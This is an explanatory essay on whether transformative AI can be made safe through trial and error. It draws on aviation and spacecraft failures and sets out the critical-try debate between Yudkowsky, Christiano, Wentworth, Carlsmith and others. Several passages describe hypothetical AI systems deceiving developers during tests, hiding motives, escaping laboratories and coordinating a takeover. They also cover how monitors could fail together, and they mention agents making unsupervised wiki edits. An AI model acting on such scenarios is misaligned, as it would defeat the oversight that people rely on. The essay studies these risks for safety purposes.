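# Developing transformative AI without trial and error: proof and testing before deployment, and cascading failures in critical infrastructure

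## How engineers learn from failure, and what that requires

Trial and error means improving a design by using it, observing its failures and correcting them. Most technologies that once killed people regularly, including bridges and aircraft, became safe largely this way. Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, including systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Some researchers argue that trial and error cannot make such systems safe, because an early mistake might be impossible to correct. Others think it will still work if developers are careful. Proposals to replace or supplement trial and error range from mathematical proof before release to stronger defences in society.

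When a machine breaks, engineers usually find out which part failed and why, then redesign the part or change how people make and maintain it. *Fail-Succeed Paradox Plays a Role in Engineers' Design*, a Los Angeles Times review of a book by Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about the uses of failure, describes the method in roughly this way. Repeating this process for long enough can make an industry much safer. Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. In *Book Review* (2017), John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, notes that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. In 2016, scheduled airlines in the United States went a sixth year in a row without a death.

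### Bridges and the Comet

Writers on AI safety sometimes use bridges as their example instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for mathematical safety guarantees, says that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The 25% figure comes from a footnote in David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge, which the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) reproduces. McCullough wrote that some forty bridges a year fell in that decade, "or about one out of every four built". This compares the number of bridges that fell with the number built in the same years. Nobody tracked how many of the new bridges lasted, and some of those that fell were older. The railway bridge at Ashtabula,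 Ohio, had stood for eleven years when it collapsed in December 1876, killing eighty people. The collapse rate for new bridges could therefore be well below 25%.

It is also unclear whether a lack of theory was the main problem. *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887) blames nearly all the disasters on defects that an efficient inspection system would easily have found. If that is right, engineers already knew enough to prevent most of the collapses. The book also reports at least forty collapses a year, while McCullough gives about two hundred for the whole of the 1880s, half that rate.

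The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, is a much better-documented case. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, reconstructs it in detail. The Comet entered service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. The Indian inquiry blamed the storm, concluding that either severe gusts or the pilot's efforts to counter them had overstressed the airframe. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea near Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying, and De Havilland made modifications to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", including engine fire, flutter of the control surfaces, and fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads, in the wing. The list did not include fatigue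 in the fuselage, which nobody suspected. Comets went back into service on 23 March, and sixteen days later a third one broke up near Naples, killing 21.

After the Naples crash, the investigators put a complete fuselage in a tank, filled it with water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. They used water because it barely compresses, so a rupture would not blow the specimen apart and they could repair it and carry on. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, it failed at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. Searchers used that finding and a scale model of the break-up to choose a new area of sea floor to search off Elba. Within hours they recovered a piece of the cabin roof with two more squarish windows and clear marks of fatigue.

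De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue. In the summer of 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, the company ran a prototype fuselage through pressure cycles until it cracked, also at a window corner. The crack worried no one because the fuselage had lasted 16,000 cycles and the planned life was 10,000, but production aircraft were wearing out after about 1,000 cycles.

De Havilland's fatigue test made the Comet fuselage look some sixteen times as durable as those in service because the company had already used the same prototype for a strength test. Engineers had pumped it up to twice its working pressure, though the rules required only 1.33 times. The overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners, an effect called cold-working, which made it more resistant to fatigue. Production Comets had not been through this, so the fatigue test result did not apply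 to them. From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been through strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service after four years, and airliner windows have been oval since.

### Three conditions

Learning of this kind depends on three conditions:

1. People notice the failure.
2. The failure is survivable: it leaves people able to repair the damage and try again.
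3. The failure teaches something true of the next design.

The later sections test each of these for AI. None of them is automatic even in aviation.

A crashed airliner is hard to miss, but the cause of the crash can be hard to identify. The official explanation for Calcutta has always been the storm, although the FAA now counts the crash as the first in a series of three structural break-ups. As an industry gets safer, accidents become rare and investigators have to work from near misses, which are easier to overlook. Downer gives the example of a flight controller who almost confuses two call signs. The controller may come within a moment of catastrophe without ever realising it, and leave no trace for anyone else to find.

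In the second condition, "survivable" means that the people who have to learn from the failure survive it. Ninety-nine passengers and crew died in the three Comets, but the investigators, the spare fuselages and the rest of the aircraft industry remained. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, focuses on projects that can't recover from failure this way. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) It contrasts them with the work of an engineer who can build another toaster if the first has a flaw. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

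A small failure can also become too severe to survive if it spreads. When one Comet broke up, it put no extra load on the Comets still flying. But when a power line drops out, the power it was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines. In a cascading failure, each failure overloads other parts or gives them wrong information, making them fail too. Cascading failures matter most in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society, such as electricity, payments and communications.

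*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) studies the third condition most closely. Regulators appear to certify a new jetliner by testing its parts and calculating how reliable the whole will be. Downer argues that tests and models cannot support such precise predictions, because no one can be sure that a test resembles real use in every way that matters. The predictions still come true, which Downer attributes to manufacturers changing the basic design so slowly that decades of service records still apply to a new jetliner. For example, they put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used both for decades.

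Concorde broke with this habit by using a radical design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, while the Boeing 737 made some 232 million flights over the same period. Downer estimates from this record that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. One crash is weak evidence for a crash rate, but Concorde's record gives no reason to think that a radical design can be as reliable as an established one. Engineers are even less able to learn from failures in nuclear reactors. There were roughly 400 reactors in 2011, of many types and each adapted to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that the failed designs had little bearing on other plants. If they were right, engineers could also learn little about those plants from the accidents. Downer concludes that anyone with a fundamentally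 different design would have to start again almost from the beginning.

Engineers can also forget lessons that still apply. In a lecture reported by Northwestern University (2012), Petroski described how John Roebling's Niagara Bridge of the 1850s relied on weight, stiffness, stays and trusses to withstand storms. After earlier bridges succeeded, he said, later engineers gradually cut back on these features to save money, which led to the unstable Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

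### Testing, verification and validation

When engineers cannot count on learning from failures in use, they have to find faults before deployment. Deployment here means letting a system act outside its tests, including inside the company that built it. A model that writes code for its developer's staff is deployed, even if the public has never heard of it.

Testing, verification and validation are easily confused ways of checking a product before deployment. Testing means trying the product on particular cases. Verification means showing that the product meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation means showing that the specification is the right one. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements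 Engineering for Software and Systems*).

The specification for a toddler's stair gate might say that the gate must stay shut against a push of a certain force anywhere on its face. An engineer can test the gate by pushing it hard in twenty places, or verify it by calculating, from the strength of the latch and the bars, that no push up to that force can open it. If a toddler then drags a box over and climbs across the top, the gate has still met its specification, because the specification left out climbing. Someone doing validation, perhaps by watching real toddlers, should have caught that omission before the gate went on sale.

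The categories overlap in practice. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists testing as one way to do either verification or validation, along with analysis, inspection and demonstration. The Comet passed verification for strength by a wide margin. Validation failed because the authorities did not understand how repeated pressurisation affects a cabin, and they set the same fatigue requirements for pressurised and unpressurised aircraft. In computing, verification often has the narrower sense of mathematical proof. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that testing is widely used but gives no formal guarantees, while formal verification gives guarantees but works poorly for large systems and for properties that are hard to write as formulas.

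### AI systems in late 2026

AI systems can do longer and longer tasks alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Everyday work is also messier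 than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Even so, AI now speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at the developer Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI does research there. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks by themselves, may also have little supervision. In a post of October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison's best guess is that a swarm of agents made most of a series of stray edits to public wikis that began in May. Willison (2026) connects the edits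 with agents in training for research tasks.

### Four positions

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about how to proceed. Yudkowsky and those who share his view hold that the decisive attempt with AI far more capable than people cannot be repeated, so trial and error fails where it matters. Supporters of staged release hold that developers can learn what they need from weaker systems and limited releases if they widen access step by step and correct faults as they appear. Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, in which developers of sufficiently dangerous systems must first supply a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a mathematical model of the world and a precise specification of acceptable effects. Advocates of resilience expect some failures to get past every check and would focus on helping society absorb them.

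## The case that the decisive attempt cannot be repeated

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee new kinds of threat, act before they arrive and accept the sacrifices this requires. He also warned that habits formed in dealing with recurring disasters, such as epidemics and industrial accidents, might be poor guides to these risks.

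Much of this is true by definition, so the dispute is over which dangers belong in the class. Bostrom's list included a "badly programmed superintelligence", such as a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom set a low bar for inclusion. He counted the first atomic explosion because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although this later proved physically impossible. Inclusion therefore shows that people could not rule a danger out, but not that it is likely.

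Yudkowsky has argued for years that advanced AI belongs on the list and that the danger is very likely. Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of difficulties, *AGI Ruin*, traces most of the danger to the need to succeed on the "first critical try". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) With unlimited retries, Yudkowsky wrote, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. One chapter likens the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare by Kraus (2025). *Irretrievability;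 or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, from May 2026, concentrates on the lack of a second attempt.

### The argument in four premises

Pieced together from these works, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will be the first that could defeat every human attempt to correct or stop it.
2. Its developers will have checked their safety methods only on systems that could not do this.
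3. Conditions will differ so much between the earlier systems and this one that methods which passed every check may still fail.
4. A severe enough failure at that point would end all further attempts.

If all four are true, the first deployment of such a system, even inside the company that built it, is a critical try.

The second premise almost follows from the first. Suppose developers ran a system that could defeat all correction, to find out whether it would. If it did, the test itself would be the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two periods "Before" and "After" in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book. Developers have to align the system Before, meaning give it goals that fit their intentions, and the alignment has to carry over to After. The other three premises need evidence, and each of Yudkowsky's historical examples supports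 a different one.

### Viking 1 and the means of repair

The Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976. No technician could reach it, so its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, controllers sent an update to protect the ageing battery. By Yudkowsky's account, the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. NASA also attributes the loss to a faulty command from Earth. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reports that engineers tried for several months to regain contact before giving up. Yudkowsky mistakenly writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, which NASA had shut down in August 1980 (*On this day in space! Aug. 7, 1980*), but this error does not affect the argument.

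Viking supports the first premise because it shows that an error can destroy the mechanism for fixing errors. Yudkowsky compares such a mechanism to an aircraft's wings, which hold the plane up but don't make it weightless. A developer who can retrain an AI system or switch it off also relies on equipment and procedures that might fail. But the lander had worked for six years beyond its primary mission when it stopped communicating, so the example is no reason to think repair channels are useless.

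Viking also failed by accident, whereas the first premise is about a system that might resist correction. To support that premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they expect a superintelligence to think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody has anticipated. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus suggests that AI companies and laboratories that handle dangerous biology could improve their security, that cheap language models could read everything a more capable system writes, and that billions of other AI agents might stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a scheme in which several superintelligences police one another would also get only one real trial. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such a scheme removes the critical try, but it doesn't show that the scheme would fail.

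### The Mars Observer and the change of conditions

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in August 1993, eleven months after launch, and never regained it. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the spacecraft had turned off its transmitter to protect it from shock while pressurising the propellant tanks. (Yudkowsky places the explosion at the restart of the engine, but the engine was not due to fire for another three days.) An independent board examined 60 possible failures and found no conclusive evidence for any of them. It judged that oxidiser had most probably leaked past valves during the flight, met fuel in the tubing, ignited and burst the tubing.

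The board's findings, summarised in the American Institute of Physics's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), support the third premise better than Yudkowsky's own account does. NASA had planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 managers postponed this until the spacecraft was close to Mars, because early pressurisation had reportedly caused problems on other spacecraft. Valves meant to work for five days near Earth now had to hold for eleven months in much colder conditions. A lesson from earlier spacecraft thus helped create the conditions in which this one probably failed. The board concluded that the project had relied too heavily on hardware, software and procedures from "fundamentally different" missions.

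But the valves' intended working life was known, and someone could have checked it against the new schedule. The loss is therefore evidence that a competent organisation can overlook a change it made itself, and weaker evidence that some changes are impossible to foresee. Yudkowsky expects AI developers to do worse than NASA on both counts, because they understand the inner workings of their systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood chemistry and space.

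Unlike a valve, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making a co-worker, Bob, mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. His good behaviour in the town would prove little, since the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. A developer could try to solve this problem by tricking a weaker AI system into believing that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real chance. Any inference from the first to the second depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

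In one online discussion, Yudkowsky used made-up numbers to illustrate how much might change when AI systems become able to kill everyone. In the example, two dozen things change. Developers have already noticed early signs of twelve, and they foresee another six and reproduce them in the laboratory. The remaining six are surprises. If a third of the developers' safety measures then fail, Yudkowsky wrote, everyone dies.

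Another participant replied that developers could make the measures redundant, so that any one would be enough. If six safety measures each have a two-in-three chance of surviving the surprises, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six work is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If only one has to work, disaster requires all six to fail, and the chance of that is (1/3)^6, or about 0.14%. This second figure is too low if the measures tend to fail together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. For example, six monitoring programs trained on similar data might all miss the same trick.

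Kraus asks why there should be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and the first system powerful enough that its failure would be irreversible. If capabilities rise smoothly, developers could align each generation with help from the last. Smooth progress would make each step smaller, which would weaken the third premise, but there would still be a moment when a takeover first becomes possible. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Mars Observer, a probe that was lost even though it travelled to Mars continuously.

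### The Maginot Line and the end of further attempts

Neither spacecraft loss supports the fourth premise, since NASA survived both and sent other missions. Yudkowsky's example of an attempt that could not be repeated is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French planners had studied the First World War closely and built forts that, in Yudkowsky's view, would easily have won it. They defended the forested Ardennes more lightly because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. In 1940 the German army came through faster, under air cover, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

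Yudkowsky uses the same example to answer the common objection that people will get many attempts at making AI safe because they will build many systems. The objection treats many attempts at the parts as many attempts at the whole. French soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers, and losing one skirmish did not lose the war, but the war could be lost only once. Yudkowsky also draws a comparison with business, where a new company can make many attempts at a good athletic shoe but has only one attempt at becoming a successful company before the money runs out.

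The example understates Yudkowsky's case in one respect. France was liberated four years later because it had powerful allies that had not fallen. If AI killed or permanently disempowered everyone, no allies would be left to help.

In another respect the comparison overstates the danger. Germany also had only one attempt at the invasion, and it succeeded. The lack of a second attempt makes failure far worse, but not more likely. To show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that current methods will probably give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a language model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus notes that evolution had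 no engineers who could stop the process, look at the results and add new test cases. He regards the difficulty of alignment as an open question, and the four premises do not settle it.

### The arithmetic of repeated ruin

There may also be more than one critical try. Several companies are building advanced AI, and each new generation could bring its own chance of disaster. Yudkowsky borrows the term "gambler's ruin" for what happens to a bettor who loses everything and can place no more bets. If every attempt carries the same probability of ruin, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of surviving n of them is

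(1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance of ruin per attempt, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of surviving every attempt so far falls below one half at the 69th. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of surviving 100 is about 90%. A risk that looks tolerable once can become intolerable when repeated, and no constant risk above zero is low enough to repeat indefinitely.

The model relies on the strong assumption that the risk never changes. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every attempt because developers keep learning, the chance of surviving any number of attempts never falls below about 98%. If it instead doubles with every attempt because the systems keep getting more powerful, the chance of survival drops below one half after six attempts.

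The result also depends on the risks of separate attempts being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the standard safety method has a fatal flaw that would appear at the first attempt, and that otherwise the method always works. Anyone who survives the first attempt will survive the rest, so the overall chance of survival is 99%, however many attempts there are. The model also assumes that the attempts go on indefinitely. Sam Marks, a safety researcher who replied to *Irretrievability*, accepts that each level of capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, but expects only a finite number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AI systems that can manage the rest. Marks also thinks that work on weaker systems can substantially lower the risk in each round. The 37% therefore illustrates how risks accumulate and should not be taken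 as a forecast for AI.

### When the problems stay hidden

Trial and error can also fail even when no single attempt is decisive. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth starts with two widely discussed ways this could happen with AI, a sudden jump in capabilities and a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. He then adds simpler ones, in which people don't notice the problem.

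One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same problems as before and eventually more of them. Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. This removes the faults that people notice, but it also favours any fault that they systematically overlook, even if the model is too weak to deceive anyone deliberately.

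People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works perfectly, and the person who asked for it builds the generator and shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real, less deadly case. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so no short laboratory test could have revealed it.

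Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for a candidate with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaigner can try different messages and see which ones work. Nobody can test advice to Bob in the same way without already knowing what would count as good for him.

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it. In these cases they fail to notice it, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about survival. Both problems can occur together, because a hidden fault might first become visible at the critical try. Wentworth admits that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and that humanity has survived, but thinks this is because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

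Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because if it works for AI, people will probably survive anyway. A critic in the replies called this a false choice, because trial and error can work to any degree and there may be some threshold above which people survive. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so its overall effect might or might not get developers past that threshold. Wentworth answered that the middle cases are rare, since companies already fix the faults that customers complain about, and extra research on human feedback would seldom change the outcome. But this is a prediction about how hard the problem is, and the examples don't establish it. The cases of the software executive and leaded petrol illustrate how feedback can mislead, but not how often it will mislead AI developers or whether they will catch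 the mistake in time.

Another reply argued that trial and error may eventually find a solution, but developers can make only as many attempts as time allows before a catastrophe. This version of the argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities or a sharp line between success and failure.

### Why the remedy is to stop

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from experiments on earlier systems, though critics often read him as denying it. *Irretrievability* says that NASA learned a good deal from earlier probes, and that the Mars Observer might have failed sooner with less experience, but that NASA had not learned enough. *AGI Ruin* likewise grants that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but it is so pessimistic about the value of that information that the misreading is understandable. Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the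 claim that such experiments teach nothing and the claim that there is only one critical try. Another researcher, Joe Carlsmith, stresses that developers still learn from failures that people survive. The disagreement is about how much of what developers learn will carry over to the decisive attempt, which Yudkowsky's analogies cannot quantify.

Yudkowsky is also misread as wanting a mathematical proof of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. He writes that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No." A proof covers a mathematical description of a system, and the description may be wrong. They give the example of a computer memory whose circuit diagram implies that no program can alter a certain protected cell. In a "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly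 rewrites the cells on either side, causing an electrical disturbance that changes the protected cell.

They approve of society taking justified risks and do not ask for certainty. In 2022, Yudkowsky said that an AI system that could carry out some vital task would be acceptable if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. They think current methods fall far short of even that standard. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where the right response is to stop rather than check the seat belts.

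Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that development should stop. Yudkowsky argues that good engineers succeed at tasks with little room for error partly because they refuse hopeless ones. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing would decline, because careful procedure cannot make up for the lack of a theory of how such a virus would work. A much better theory of AI could in principle change this conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories.

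Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, however, that anyone could tell when the theory was good enough. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes hypothetical aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which a vast number of successful predictions support. One of the few signs that the laws break down at extreme speeds is a small oddity in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to forbid the delivery because of that oddity, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a real regulator probably wouldn't realise this. For the same reason, they have little hope that an international coalition could build superintelligence safely.

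A halt by one company or country would not be enough. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares now propose a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

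## The case for learning through staged release

The main alternative to a halt is to keep building, release each system gradually and correct its faults before the next one arrives. Some researchers whose arguments support this approach accept that there may be a critical try. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, opens with a long list of agreements. Christiano thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that there may be no warning beforehand that convinces everyone. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much researchers can learn before then.

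Yudkowsky often imagines a system that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano thinks training works against this, because developers keep rewarding models for impressive results, which weeds out models that hold back. He expects that before any system can design molecular machines powerful enough to overpower people, an earlier one will have done something only slightly less impressive. Developers can also keep training a system as its abilities grow, so they don't have to align a weak system and hope that its good behaviour survives a sudden leap to superintelligence.

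Christiano also rejects the comparison with evolution and prefers one with animal breeding. He expects that if careful breeders had selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would keep those traits across the present range of human ability, and might lose them only at levels far beyond it.

The point about hidden abilities does not address hidden motives. A system could show everything it can do and still conceal what it would do with a real chance at power, and Yudkowsky expects such deception to hide other faults too. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the faults it hides hardly matter, because deception alone would be fatal. If they succeed, they can see the other faults and work on them. This shortens the list of problems, but success then depends heavily on what researchers can learn about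 deception from models that are still bad at it.

In a comment that a participant quotes under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Sam Marks suggests that deceptive behaviour may appear before AI systems can deceive people competently, "giving us some chances to iterate". Another participant adds that developers can study a fault if it appears early, and if it appears late, they can first get a lot of safety research out of systems that don't yet have it. The difficult case is a fault that developers train away in its early, clumsy form but that later returns in a form they can't see. Marks thinks the value of preparing with weaker systems depends on how long developers have with them, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the later ones.

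Christiano also expects AI to help with the research. Systems that suggest ideas and spot flaws should become useful before they become catastrophically dangerous, and people can usually check research more easily than they can produce it. He argues that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it should also greatly speed up work on alignment. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI may already have doubled the pace there, but the estimate covers only capabilities and doesn't show whether alignment research has kept up.

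People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. They may therefore not be forced to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions to solve, though not much harder scientifically. He therefore argues that developers could learn enough in time, but his argument gives little assurance that they will.

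### How far careful iteration might get

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms's reply to Wentworth's essay on hidden problems, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, puts rough numbers on the hope that iterative design can work. Harms imagines an AI system called Yunna, roughly equal to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to be corrigible, meaning she accepts correction and shutdown, but their training examples contain mistakes. They control how many copies of her run, read her reasoning in ordinary language and set traps to catch her misbehaving. A wise and cautious person is in charge, and no rival is racing to overtake the project.

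Harms guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining this project, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about what corrigibility is a 70% chance. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms offers the figures as thinking aloud. They are for a better-run project than any company is likely to manage, and Harms calls an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless. But 11% is still well above the zero that Wentworth's argument seems to imply.

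Wentworth objected that training might reward Yunna for writing that she had searched her own mind for schemes, but it couldn't reward her for actually searching. Harms compared the training to teaching algebra. A pupil who passes one test might be cheating, but after enough varied tests, some with the teacher out of the room, it is reasonable to say the pupil knows algebra. Wentworth answered that people who measure something easy in place of something hard are often not measuring what they think they are. The comparison is also weaker for motives than for skills, because a pupil can't fake the ability to solve equations for long, but a system that understood it was being tested could fake good intentions.

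### Which critical tries could people avoid?

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He first points out that critical tries need not be alarming. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one, because a drinker who swallows deadly poison can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly safe. People have also got difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The claim that AI allows no such practice needs its own argument.

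Carlsmith then looks for the point at which human survival starts to depend on what AI systems choose to do. Before that point, AI systems couldn't take over even if they tried. He calls the power to kill or disempower all humans a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four ways these systems could gain it.

| Who holds decisive power | What would bring disaster | How people might prevent it |
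|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems able to coordinate | They all try, and work together | Depend less on AI systems to restrain one another, and block coordination |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Each seeks power for itself, and people cannot recover in time | Very hard, because blocking coordination is not enough |
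| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Each seeks power for itself, and people fail to correct them | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever holds decisive power. They could spread power widely and keep improving defensive technology, although this would fail if one system copied or improved itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. The defenders might also have to be AI systems, since a bank facing a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent guard. Defending against one system therefore tends to create a group of systems that could overpower people together, and people would have no way to stop them if the guards joined the hackers.

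People could rely partly on tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and on technology whose properties they can check. They could also deny AI systems the private channels they would need to conspire. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against systems somewhat more capable than people, but doubts it would work against far more capable ones. If development continues, he expects that some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by coordinating.

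Systems might also take over without plotting together. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may not have if it comes after a few days. Many systems would be unlikely to act in the same week unless something prompted them all. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could prompt them by making success more likely, or that one system's visible attempt could encourage others to join.

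This analysis supports staged release only up to a point. Limited access can help keep one new system from gaining decisive power. But when a release goes well, companies widen access and put more AI agents into the economy, which brings the dangers from several systems closer. There may also be no clear point at which to stop, because, as Carlsmith notes, each system in a series may have only a somewhat better chance of winning than the last. He adds that developers are also making a critical try when they call a system safe because it is unable to do serious harm, since they are relying on their estimate of its abilities.

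In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, a participant who has watched war games about an AI race suggests two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first by running realistic tests close to the conditions of use and preventing the system from recognising them. They can also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and rewarding AI systems for cooperating. The participant still puts the chance that current company plans fail at 80% or 90%, partly because competition leaves so little time. In the war games, chief executives overruled AI systems that asked them to slow down.

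### OpenAI's policy and its premise

OpenAI has made learning by use its policy, under the name iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive suddenly, when systems that solved toy problems would become able to change the world. In that case, developers could only prepare by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

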